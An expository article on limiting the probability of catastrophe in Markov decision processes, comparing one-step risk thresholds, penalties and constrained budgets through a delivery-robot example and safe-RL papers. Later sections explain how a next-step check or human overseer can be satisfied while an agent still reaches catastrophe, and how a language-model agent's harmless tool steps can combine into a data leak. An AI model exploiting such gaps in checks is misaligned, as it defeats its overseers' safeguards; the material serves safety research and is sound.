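# Limiting catastrophic risk in Markov decision processes by the probability of reaching an unacceptable state

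## Markov decision processes, unacceptable states and the risk of one step

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model came from operations research in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and engineers use it, and it is the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions bring reward.

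In many problems modelled as Markov decision processes, a few outcomes, such as a crash, are so bad that the people responsible want to make them impossible or very unlikely, whatever the agent might gain by risking them. One way to do this is to check, before each action, how likely it is to lead to a state the agent must never enter, and to reject the action if the probability is too high. That probability depends on how far ahead one looks and on what one assumes the agent will do afterwards.

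### The model

At each time step the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and chooses an action a. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then moves to a next state s′. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of arriving in s′ after taking a in s. For any s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. The steps can be any succession of decisions and need not be equally spaced in time. Most MDPs also include a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step and tries to accumulate.

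"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

When modelling risk, it is easy to choose a state that violates the Markov condition. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, studied a tank with random inflows that feeds a distillation column, where one danger is that the tank level leaves its permitted range. If the state records only the time step, the Markov condition fails. An agent that knows only the time has to assign the same risk to a full tank and a half-empty one, whereas an agent that remembers keeping the outflow shut can infer that the tank is more likely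 to overflow. Geibel and Wysotzki restored the condition by adding the past actions to the state.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a random process that moves from state to state with definite probabilities.

An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave, so P(s|s,a) = 1 for every action a. Modellers use them to represent both good and bad endings.

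### A delivery robot

A delivery robot starts at a depot and has to reach a goal. It has two actions there. "Bridge" takes it to the goal with probability 0.98 and to a crash with probability 0.02. "Ramp" takes it to a ramp with certainty.

On the ramp the robot again has two actions. "Fast" leads to the goal with probability 0.90 and to a slide with probability 0.10. "Slow" leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and to the slide with probability 0.05. In the slide the robot has lost its grip, and every action leads to the crash at the next step.

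The example has five states: depot, ramp, slide, goal and crash. The goal and crash states are absorbing. The example omits rewards because none of the risks defined below depends on them.

### Unacceptable states and one-step risk

An unacceptable state is one that someone has labelled a catastrophe. An agent that enters such a state never leaves it. In the robot example, the crash is the only unacceptable state.

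The literature has several names for unacceptable states. Geibel and Wysotzki call them error states. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, use a target set of unsafe states. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, a paper on robot safety, do not distinguish between kinds of failure, so they combine all failures into a single termination state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) distinguishes error states, where the agent's control ends with damage or injury to the agent or to something else, from non-error terminal states, where control ends normally. The crash is an error state and the goal is a non-error terminal state, although both are absorbing.

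Making an unacceptable state absorbing is partly a way to keep count of failures. A mechanic may repair a robot after a crash and send it out again, but the crash should still count even if the robot later reaches the goal.

Write U for the set of unacceptable states. The one-step risk of taking action a in state s is the probability that the very next state is in U:

one-step risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a), summed over every s′ in U

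The risk of one step is defined for a state and an action together, usually called a state-action pair. Calculating it doesn't require a policy, because the sum doesn't depend on what the agent does after reaching the next state. For the robot, the result is as follows.

| State | Action | Next state and probability | One-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Bridge | Goal 0.98, crash 0.02 | 0.02 |
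| Depot | Ramp | Ramp 1 | 0 |
| Ramp | Fast | Goal 0.90, slide 0.10 | 0 |
| Ramp | Slow | Goal 0.95, slide 0.05 | 0 |
| Slide | Any | Crash 1 | 1 |
| Goal | Any | Goal 1 | 0 |
| Crash | Any | Crash 1 | 1 |

For "bridge", the sum has one term, the 0.02 for the crash. For "fast" and "slow", it has no terms, since neither the goal nor the slide is in U. In the last row, the formula gives 1 because the crash leads only to itself, but this value doesn't affect any decision.

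The label does not have to be all or nothing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a paper on guardrails for AI systems, give each next state its own probability of harm, written P_harm(s′) here for short. The risk of an action is then a weighted sum over all next states:

graded one-step risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × P_harm(s′), summed over every s′

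Suppose an action leads to a dry floor with probability 0.7, a wet floor with probability 0.2 and the top of a staircase with probability 0.1, and the probabilities of harm in those states are 0, 0.05 and 0.5. The graded risk is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.06. If every P_harm is either 0 or 1, the weighted sum equals the plain sum, because the harmful states contribute their full probability and the others contribute nothing.

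The graded form is useful when nobody can clearly separate harmful states from harmless ones, or when harm does not show up in the data. Bengio and colleagues mention that a language model with knowledge of human preferences might supply the harm probabilities, "perhaps unreliably". P_harm(s′) is ambiguous, because it could mean the chance of harm in s′ itself or the chance of harm at any time after reaching s′, and the two can differ enormously. A one-step risk in the strict sense uses the first meaning, which gives the slide a P_harm of 0.

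### Risks that look further ahead

Long-run risk is the probability of ever reaching an unacceptable state, given a starting point and a policy. In symbols:

long-run risk(s,π) = Pr(the state is in U at some time t ≥ 0, given a start in s and actions chosen by π)

Geibel and Wysotzki use this definition. The risk equals 1 if s is already unacceptable and 0 if s is a harmless absorbing state such as the goal. In every other state it depends on the policy, which is the main formal difference from one-step risk. For example, the long-run risk of standing on the ramp depends on how often the robot will go fast. The risk of a state-action pair is defined the same way, except that the agent takes action a first and then follows π.

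The minimum long-run risk is the lowest long-run risk that any policy can achieve from a given state or after a given action. Huh and Yang use it to identify the states from which an agent can still keep the probability of catastrophe within a tolerance α. These are the states whose minimum long-run risk is at most α.

The risk within h steps is the probability of reaching an unacceptable state in the next h steps under a given policy. For a state-action pair with h = 1, it is the one-step risk. It never falls as h grows, and it approaches the long-run risk. Every run of the robot example ends within three steps, so the risk within three steps equals the long-run risk there.

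In other problems the horizon matters a great deal. Jang and colleagues work with the complementary quantity, the probability of having stayed safe up to time t, and point out that over an infinite horizon it is typically zero from every state, unless the system can be made safe almost surely. A machine that runs forever with some fixed chance of failure at every step will eventually fail, however small that chance is. Its long-run risk is 1 from every state, so only the risk within h steps is useful for comparing states.

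A dead end is a state that is not yet unacceptable but leads to an unacceptable one with certainty, whatever the agent does, so its minimum long-run risk is 1. The slide is a dead end. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied such states as an obstacle to learning, because the agent goes on choosing actions that cannot change how the episode ends. Their conference slides note a practical difficulty, which is that they assume the agent receives a signal when it enters an undesired terminal state, but it receives none when it enters a dead end, possibly long before the catastrophe.

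The number of steps from a dead end to an unacceptable state varies with the problem, and in the robot example it is one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that every path from a dead end finishes within some fixed number of steps, although the definition of a dead end does not require this limit.

A medical case shows why the notation needs to keep one-step risk separate. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied patients with sepsis in intensive care. They define a dead end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. For each treatment, they separate the probability of an immediate bad ending, which is the one-step risk, from the probability of moving into a dead end. For "fast" on the ramp, the one-step risk is 0 and the probability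 of moving into a dead end is 0.10.

Planning research uses "dead end" in a slightly different sense. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as any state from which the goal is unreachable. By that definition, a robot locked in an empty room is in a dead end even though nothing bad ever happens to it. The crash is also a dead end, since the robot cannot reach the goal from there. Under the definition used here, the slide is the only dead end in the example, because the locked room is harmless and the crash is an unacceptable state.

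### Why the probability gets a limit of its own

Reinforcement learning normally uses reward to represent everything an agent should care about. On this view, a catastrophe is an outcome with a large negative reward, and an agent that maximises expected reward will avoid it to the right degree. The textbook chapter takes this approach with a robot that collects empty cans. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which someone has to rescue the robot, gives a reward of −3.

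A numerical penalty seems fine for a flat battery. It makes a rescue about as bad as three lost cans, and somebody in the office could probably confirm or correct that figure. Choosing a penalty for an explosion in a chemical plant is much harder. Geibel and Wysotzki use that example and argue that the return should reflect the plant's yield, and that it seems inappropriate to include a penalty for the explosion in it as well when human lives are at stake.

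Their second objection is that, even if one is willing to put a number on catastrophe, the size of the penalty does not show how large the resulting risk is. Suppose one route earns 3 units more than another but adds 0.02 to the probability of catastrophe. With a penalty of 100, the added risk reduces the expected return by 2 units, so the agent takes the route. With a penalty of 200, the reduction is 4 units, so the agent declines. Neither penalty corresponds to a stated level of acceptable risk, and a change in the rewards elsewhere could reverse either choice. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) makes the related complaint that the usual criterion, expected discounted payoff, ignores catastrophic events of low probability.

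Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.9, a catastrophe ten steps away gets about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. A discounted risk therefore never exceeds the true long-run risk and often understates it.

Kolobov and colleagues distinguish catastrophes with a finite cost, such as missing a concert after buying the ticket, from those whose cost is in effect infinite, such as a death on Mount Everest. If every policy carries some chance of death, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. Kolobov and colleagues propose first choosing the policies with the lowest probability of failure, then comparing costs only among those. But they also show that a high enough finite penalty leads to the same policy, which is a fair argument for penalties.

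A penalty can be enough when the aim is the lowest possible risk, but that is usually not the aim. An operator may accept a risk of 1% and want the best performance at that level, and finding the penalty that achieves this requires calculating the risk anyway. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm does this by starting with a minimum-risk policy and gradually increasing the weight on reward until the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

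One test used a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges, a reward of 1 for reaching either of two goals and a risk limit of 0.13. The policy that maximised reward had an average value of 0.46, compared with 0.442 for the policy that minimised risk. However, when started from two of the states, the reward-maximising policy exceeded the risk limit while the minimum-risk policy stayed within it. This is an old toy problem, but the difference in average value is small, and the averages don't show that the limit was exceeded.

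The variance of the return, a measure of risk used in finance, does not help much here, because a policy that reliably reaches an error state has a very predictable return. In the same grid, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible.

The alternative is to treat expected reward and the probability of catastrophe separately, maximising the first while keeping the second below a chosen limit. But below the limit the agent has no reason to be careful, and it will take as much risk as the limit allows if doing so earns more reward. The limit may also be impossible to meet, since some problems have no policy that is safe enough.

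## Rules that limit actions by the risk of the next step

With exact transition probabilities, like those in the robot example, the simplest limit on risk is a threshold, written ε. The agent may take action a in state s only if

one-step risk(s,a) ≤ ε

At ε = 0.01 this rule rejects the bridge, whose one-step risk is 0.02, and allows the ramp, whose one-step risk is 0. On the ramp it allows both "fast" and "slow", although either can send the robot into the slide. The agent may then choose whichever allowed action earns the most reward.

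The strictest version sets ε to 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) defines an action as safe if it has no chance of leading directly to a forbidden state. A car in traffic probably has no such action, because even gentle braking carries a small chance of a collision. In practice, therefore, ε usually has to be positive.

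One-step risk does not depend on the policy, so a designer can work out the allowed actions once, before training, and the list stays correct however the agent's behaviour changes. Long-run risk does depend on the policy, and *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that limiting it can make a learning agent alternate endlessly between policies. In the paper's example, an agent can go left, which earns more reward, or right, which is safer, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.85. While the agent's policy is to go right, a single move to the left appears to have a risk of about 0.82, because the calculation assumes that the agent will go right afterwards. The agent therefore switches to always going left, but the risk of that policy is about 0.89, which is over the limit, so the agent switches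 back and the process repeats.

### When every action is too risky

In the slide, every action has a one-step risk of 1, so any threshold below 1 rules out all of the robot's actions. This can also happen when the risks are lower. On black ice, braking, steering and coasting might each carry a risk of a few per cent, and a threshold of 1% would reject all three. The car will still do something, so the designer needs another rule for this case.

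One option is to stop, which works for a delivery robot at its depot but is dangerous for a car in the fast lane. In the model, stopping is an action with its own transition probabilities, so its risk may also exceed the threshold.

Another option when no action meets the limit is to take the least risky one. Lee and colleagues define a good policy as one that, in each state, takes the best-performing action that meets the limit or, if none does, the action with the lowest risk. Their limit applies to long-run risk, but the same fallback works for one-step risk. It weakens the guarantee, because the agent may exceed ε whenever it has no alternative. In the slide it gives no guidance, since every action has a risk of 1.

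The agent can also hand over control to another policy or to a person. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious policy, obtained for example from a simulator or existing data, as a fallback while the agent explores. They prove that their method stays safe throughout learning. Such a fallback has to take over while a good action still exists; once the robot is in the slide, it is too late. Asking a person has the same weakness, and the person also needs time to answer. Waiting is itself an action, so its risk has to be acceptable too.

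### A cap on how often the agent takes a risk

A threshold treats an action with a risk just above ε in the same way as one that is certain to end in disaster. Fatemi and colleagues use a graded rule, the "security condition", which goes back to their earlier work on exploration. It limits how often a policy may choose an action:

if P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) ≥ λ, then π(a|s) ≤ 1 − λ

Here P_D is the probability of moving straight into a dead end, and F_D is the one-step risk. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading straight to death or a dead end, a doctor following the rule would choose it at most 20% of the time.

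The rule should hold for every λ that satisfies the first inequality, so the binding cap is 1 − (P_D + F_D). The robot's cap is 0.98 for the bridge and 1 for the ramp. Once on the ramp, the robot may choose "fast" at most 90% of the time and "slow" at most 95%. These caps are more informative than the threshold because P_D includes the chance of entering the slide.

As a safeguard, however, the cap is very weak. Suppose the agent has one action with risk λ and one riskless alternative, and it chooses the risky action as often as the cap allows. The risk of that single decision is then

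λ × (1 − λ)

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 at λ = 0.5. In the 80% example, a hospital with a harmless alternative could still give the dangerous treatment to 20 of every 100 patients, and about 16 of them would die. The cap has almost no effect on the small risks that matter in most engineering. It lowers the risk of choosing the bridge only from 0.02 to 0.0196. Without a riskless alternative, the total risk can exceed 0.25. If two actions each carry a risk of 0.5, an agent that chooses each half the time satisfies the rule, but its total risk is 0.5.

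The caps can also be impossible to meet, because the probabilities of the actions must add up to 1 and the caps may add up to less. In the slide, the caps are all 0. If an agent has only two actions and each has a risk of 0.6, the caps add up to 0.8.

The condition makes more sense for exploration, where an agent has to try actions to learn about them and should be steered away from those most likely to be ruinous. Fatemi and colleagues also say that applying it directly is nearly impossible, because it requires knowing every dead end and all the relevant transition probabilities. They replace it with a sufficient condition that caps the probability of choosing each action at 1 minus the action's minimum long-run risk, which a learning algorithm can estimate. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a practical version that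 uses neural networks to estimate the values and experimentally chosen thresholds to flag actions to avoid. In practice, the cap becomes a hard threshold again, but on a measure of risk that extends beyond the next step.

### A penalty in the reward

A penalty leaves every action available and makes catastrophe expensive. Set the ramp aside and suppose that the robot's only alternative to the bridge is to stay parked, at no risk and for no reward. A successful crossing is worth 10 and a crash costs C. The expected reward for crossing is

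0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × C = 9.8 − 0.02C

The robot crosses until the penalty exceeds 490. If a crossing is worth 100, it crosses until the penalty exceeds 4,900.

More generally, if success is worth R and a crash carries a penalty of C, the robot crosses whenever the probability of a crash is below R/(R + C). The penalty therefore sets a risk threshold that rises with the reward. For a crossing worth 10, a penalty of 990 gives a threshold of 0.01. If someone later raises the value of the delivery to 100 without changing the penalty, the robot will accept a crash probability of up to about 9%.

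Penalties have an advantage over a check of the next state if the agent maximises its total reward, because the penalty then counts whenever the crash happens, including after the slide.

The penalty needed to produce the safest policy depends on how much reward the agent could gain by taking more risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates this penalty for a case in which a bad action always leads to an unsafe state within H steps and a good action lets the agent avoid unsafe states forever. Unsafe states are absorbing and carry a penalty C at every step. In the worst case, the bad action earns the maximum reward for H steps before the penalties begin, while the good action earns the minimum reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, making the good action preferable even then requires a penalty of about 0.11 per step when H is 10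 and about 1.7 when H is 100. The required penalty grows with H because later penalties are discounted more. Crossing the bridge fits neither category of action, because it usually leads to the goal but occasionally to the crash.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem. It defines the "Minmax penalty" as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the optimal policy safe whatever the task's rewards, where a safe policy is one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It bounds this penalty from above and below using the environment's diameter and controllability. The diameter is roughly how long a run can take, which limits how much reward is at stake. Controllability is roughly how much the agent's choices can change the probability of an unsafe ending.

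In the parked robot example, the required penalty depends on both the reward at stake, 9.8, and the difference in risk, 0.02. Dividing the first by the second gives 490. If the difference in risk were 0.0002, the penalty would have to be about a hundred times larger.

They also prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They found that choosing an enormous penalty to be sure it is large enough can slow learning.

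Their follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), avoids the calculation by having the agent track its highest and lowest estimated state values and use the difference as the penalty. They report that this produces safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. It often helps because the penalty grows with the rewards of the task. However, the penalty does not account for how small the difference in risk may be. With accurate estimates, the values in the parked-robot problem run from 0 to a little under 10, so the penalty would be about 10 and the robot would cross the bridge.

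### A limit on the whole run

A constrained MDP limits the expected total cost of a run, separately from the reward. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as

E[Σ d(s_t)] ≤ d₀, summed over every step t until the run ends

where d(s) is the cost of being in state s and d₀ is the budget. The solution is the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget.

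This becomes a limit on the probability of catastrophe if the cost of each step is its one-step risk. Mazumdar and colleagues use the identity

long-run risk(s,π) = E[Σ one-step risk(s_t,a_t)], summed until the run ends

The run stops at the first catastrophe, so it can contain at most one. The expected number of catastrophes therefore equals the probability of having one. Each step adds its one-step risk to that expected number.

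The original robot cannot stay parked, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.01 on the risk over the whole run. The bridge carries a risk of 0.02, and every route over the ramp carries more because of the slide. At a limit of 0.02, the only policy that qualifies takes the bridge, which the next-step threshold of 0.01 ruled out.

When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can find the best policy. Its variables are the expected number of times per run that the robot takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot can stay parked instead of crossing the bridge, and let q be the expected number of crossings per run. The expected reward is 9.8q and the risk is 0.02q. A risk limit of 0.01 allows q to be at most 0.5, so the best policy is to cross with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 4.9.

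This satisfies the limit only because the robot stays at home half the time, which lowers the average risk to 1%. Every crossing still carries a risk of 2%. An operator who wants a fixed rule has to keep the robot parked and earn nothing. Fixed rules are also harder to compute. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), efficient methods exist for finding the best randomised policy under a limit on expected cost, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

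A limit on expected cost can miss more when the cost is not a single catastrophe. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with limits on fuel, carbon dioxide and wear. The fuel limit must hold at all times, because running out once strands the vehicle. The carbon dioxide limit applies to the expected amount, so clean trips can offset dirty ones. The wear limit may fail with some small probability. Control engineers limit catastrophe with a joint chance constraint, which *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) defines as a bound on the probability of being unsafe at any point in the trajectory. If the run ends at the first catastrophe, this bound is the same as the limit on expected cost used by Mazumdar and colleagues.

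When the model is unknown or too large for a linear program, a common approach is the Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget. Chow and colleagues note that this method is prone to numerical instability and makes the policy safe only in the limit, with little assurance during training. The parked robot example shows how the instability can arise. The robot always crosses if the weight is below 490 and never crosses if it is above. The solution is to cross half the time, which is optimal only when the weight is exactly 490, because crossing and not crossing then have equal value.

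Very strict budgets cause further problems. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for hard limits, argues that most existing methods suit soft limits, where some violations are tolerable, and that under hard limits they either break the limit or meet it by performing the task extremely badly. This conclusion favours the paper's own algorithm, but it fits the complaint by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that earlier work usually allowed a large total cost, such as 25, and generally failed to minimise the probability of an unsafe ending.

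### Turning the budget into limits at each step

Chow and colleagues also discuss stepwise surrogates, which replace the budget for the run with a stricter limit on each state and action. In effect, this limit is a hard threshold chosen to keep the total risk within the budget. If a run lasts at most T steps and the long-run risk must not exceed p, setting ε = p/T is enough, because T risks of at most p/T add up to at most p.

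With this rule, the agent solves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, using ordinary algorithms, and stays within the budget even while learning. But the rule is too cautious. The robot's runs last at most three steps, so a budget of 0.03 gives ε = 0.01 and the rule excludes the bridge, although crossing it uses only 0.02. Over 1,000 steps, a budget of 1% allows a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, even if 999 of the steps are harmless and the agent needs the whole budget for the other one. The agent is also guaranteed to stay within the budget only if every state it can reach has an allowed action, and the slide has none.

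Their own method gives each state its own allowance L(s), which is an upper bound on the cost still to come. It begins with a baseline policy that already meets the budget and constructs the allowances from it. In each state, the agent may then use any mix of actions for which

cost now + expected L(s′) ≤ L(s)

Any cost the agent incurs is deducted from the allowance, so if the starting state's allowance is at most d₀, the expected total cost is too. The method is less cautious than dividing the budget equally, because a state where risk is unavoidable can have a larger allowance than a harmless one. Chow and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional planning problem in 2018 and found that it balanced performance and safety better than common alternatives. The method needs a safe policy to start from, and its allowances contain information about later steps that one-step risk lacks.

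### What each rule guarantees and requires

| Rule | Guarantee | What the designer must know | Result for the robot at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ε on one-step risk | No step has a risk above ε, provided some action always passes | One-step risk of each available action | At ε = 0.01, rejects the bridge and allows the ramp |
| Security condition | The agent chooses a risky action at most a fraction 1 − λ of the time | Dead ends, and the probability of entering them or a bad ending | Bridge at most 98% of the time, ramp without limit |
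| Penalty C | The safest policy if C is large enough, and no stated level of risk otherwise | Reward at stake and how much the agent's choices change the risk | If it can stay parked, crosses the bridge until C exceeds 490 |
| Constrained MDP with budget p | Long-run risk from the starting state is at most p, if any policy can achieve that | All transition probabilities, or a way to learn them | At p = 0.01, no policy qualifies unless the robot can stay parked |

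Of these rules, only the threshold is easy for an operator to apply to an agent that somebody else built. It requires the proposed action and an estimate of its risk, and it works whether or not the agent has learned to be careful. The security condition requires control over how the agent randomises. Penalties and constrained MDPs act through planning or training, so they help only if the planning or training succeeds. If it fails and the finished agent proposes to cross the bridge, a separate check has to stop it.

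## What a check of the next state misses

A separate check on one-step risk can work as designed and still let the agent reach a catastrophe. To exclude estimation errors, assume the check uses the true transition probabilities and applies the threshold ε to every action the agent proposes.

### Small risks add up

Suppose an agent starts outside the unacceptable states and takes T steps, each with a one-step risk of at most ε. After the first step it is still safe with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is, the second step again leaves it safe with probability at least 1 − ε, so it gets through both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Continuing in the same way gives (1 − ε)^T after T steps, and therefore

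risk within T steps ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

The simple sum Tε is larger because it adds the full ε for every step, even though there is no further risk after a run ends in catastrophe. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each action meets the threshold in whatever state the agent has reached.

Suppose someone carries the delivery robot back to the depot after each trip, so it crosses the bridge repeatedly. Each crossing has a risk of exactly 0.02, so the probability of a crash within fifty crossings is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The probability passes one half at the 35th crossing. Adding the risks gives 50 × 0.02 = 1, a correct but useless upper bound. When the total risk is small, the two calculations give almost the same result.

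The table shows the highest total risk that a threshold permits.

| Limit on one-step risk | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To guarantee a total risk of at most 1% over 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. A driving system that chooses an action ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

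These figures are upper limits, and an agent that rarely takes actions close to the threshold will stay well below them. But the check gives the agent no reason to do so, and an agent that gets more reward from risky actions may take most of the risk the threshold allows.

The result of the check also depends on the length of a step, which the designer chooses. If crossing the bridge is a single action with a risk of 0.02, a check with a threshold of 0.01 rejects it. If the designer models the same crossing as ten shorter moves of equal risk, each has a one-step risk of about 0.002 and the check allows all ten, though the total risk is still 0.02. A threshold on one-step risk therefore means little unless one also knows how long a step lasts and how many steps the agent will take.

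### Dangers that arrive later

At ε = 0.01, the check stops the robot from crossing the bridge but lets it take the ramp and go fast there. Going fast on the ramp ends in a crash with probability 0.10, five times the risk of the bridge. Going slowly on it still carries a risk of 0.05.

A stricter threshold can therefore make the robot less safe. At ε = 0.02, the robot is allowed to use the bridge, and the lowest long-run risk it can achieve is 0.02. At ε = 0.01, it has to use the ramp, which raises the lowest achievable risk to 0.05.

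At ε = 0.01, the bound limits the total risk over three steps to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The route over the ramp takes at most three steps, but its risk exceeds this limit because the bound assumes that the agent meets the threshold at every step. The robot does so at the depot and on the ramp, and its risk within those two steps is 0. The slide has no allowed action, so the robot cannot meet the threshold at the third step.

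An agent that has obeyed the rule so far can thus reach a state where it cannot obey it. This is hard to spot in a record of the robot's decisions, because the robot never chooses a forbidden action when an allowed one is available. An inspector who looks only for such choices will find nothing wrong, even after a crash.

A designer might try to ensure that the robot always has an allowed action by treating the slide as unacceptable too. "Fast" then has a risk of 0.10 and "slow" a risk of 0.05, so at ε = 0.01 the ramp has no allowed action either. If the designer also treats the ramp as unacceptable, only the bridge remains, and its risk of 0.02 is too high. No policy in this example can keep to a threshold of 0.01 from start to finish. The one-step risks at the depot don't reveal this, because the ramp appears perfectly safe.

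Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can prevent it by changing course just before it happens, and "non-local" if it cannot. In their experiments, they had a person watch a program learning to play Atari video games and block its catastrophic actions. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, they declared the bottom of the screen off limits to the agent's paddle. This catastrophe is locally avoidable because the paddle can always move up just before it gets there. Losing a point is often non-local, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

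Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and needed no skill at the games. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that such blocking would work in a case like the slide. They expected some driving catastrophes to be locally avoidable and others not.

Whether an outcome is locally avoidable depends on the dynamics. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on two versions of a task in which a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's acceleration differs between the versions, and the collision is locally avoidable in only one.

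A check of only the next state can detect a danger too late to avoid it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. In a step of a tenth of a second it covers 2 metres, so the check would let it drive on until a wall is about 2 metres away, 23 metres after it should have started braking. Xu and colleagues' method instead simulates several steps ahead before each action, and they report that it caused fewer catastrophes than the methods they compared it with.

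### The same action in a safe and an unsafe policy

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows by counterexample that a list of forbidden actions is not always enough, even if it includes every action that could lead to trouble later.

"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" defines safety for robots that explore unfamiliar surroundings as the ability to get home. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ. For a model helicopter learning to fly, that means being able to land when the fuel runs low. This condition is stricter than avoiding a crash, because an agent can be unharmed and still unable to return, like a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift.

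The counterexample has a home state S, two other states, B and F, and a state E that can't be left. E can be treated as the unacceptable state.

| State | Action | Next state and probability | One-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | a | B 0.8, E 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | a | F 1 | 0 |
| B | b | S 1 | 0 |
| B | c | B 0.9, E 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F | b | B 1 | 0 |

Under one policy, the agent takes action a in state S and then moves between B and F forever. The only risk comes at the first step, so the policy's long-run risk is 0.2. The agent can return home from both B and F, which makes the policy safe at a level of 0.8.

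Another policy also begins with a, but takes c repeatedly once it reaches B. After n uses of c, it has avoided E with probability 0.8 × 0.9^n. Its total risk is 28% after one use and 72% after ten, and approaches 100% as n grows.

Both policies take action a in state S and visit B. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that neither this state-action pair nor the state B can be classed as safe or unsafe, because safety also depends on how many times the agent visits a state, and hence on the policy.

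Forbidding c would separate these two policies, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent shuttles between S and B, taking a on the way out and b on the way back. The safe policy also takes a in S, and b carries no risk. Yet after ten outings the agent has ended up in E with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. To prevent this with a fixed list of forbidden actions, the designer would have to forbid either leaving S or returning to it.

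Forbidding c can also be too strict. If the required safety level is 0.7, an agent may use c once and then stop, because 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A second use would lower the figure to 0.648, below the required level. A fixed list cannot limit the agent to one use, because it either always allows c or always forbids it.

The designer could avoid the difficulty by recording in the state how often the agent has taken each risk, much as Geibel and Wysotzki added past actions to the state of their tank. B after one outing and B after nine would then be different states, which the list could treat differently, but the number of states can become very large. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that when the transition probabilities are uncertain, even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute but may rule out some safe policies.

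### Harm made of harmless steps

In the robot example, everyone can agree that the crash is the catastrophe, but sometimes the harm lies in a combination of steps. An agent's job may include reading confidential files and sending emails, but emailing the contents of a confidential file to an outsider is a leak. Whether "email sent" is an unacceptable state therefore depends on what the agent did beforehand.

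Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, study this problem in software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as file access and email. They include the relevant history in the state, which records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two entries never decrease.

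Twelve fixed rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. If an agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, its level is "violated", which is absorbing. A leak is then an unacceptable state like any other.

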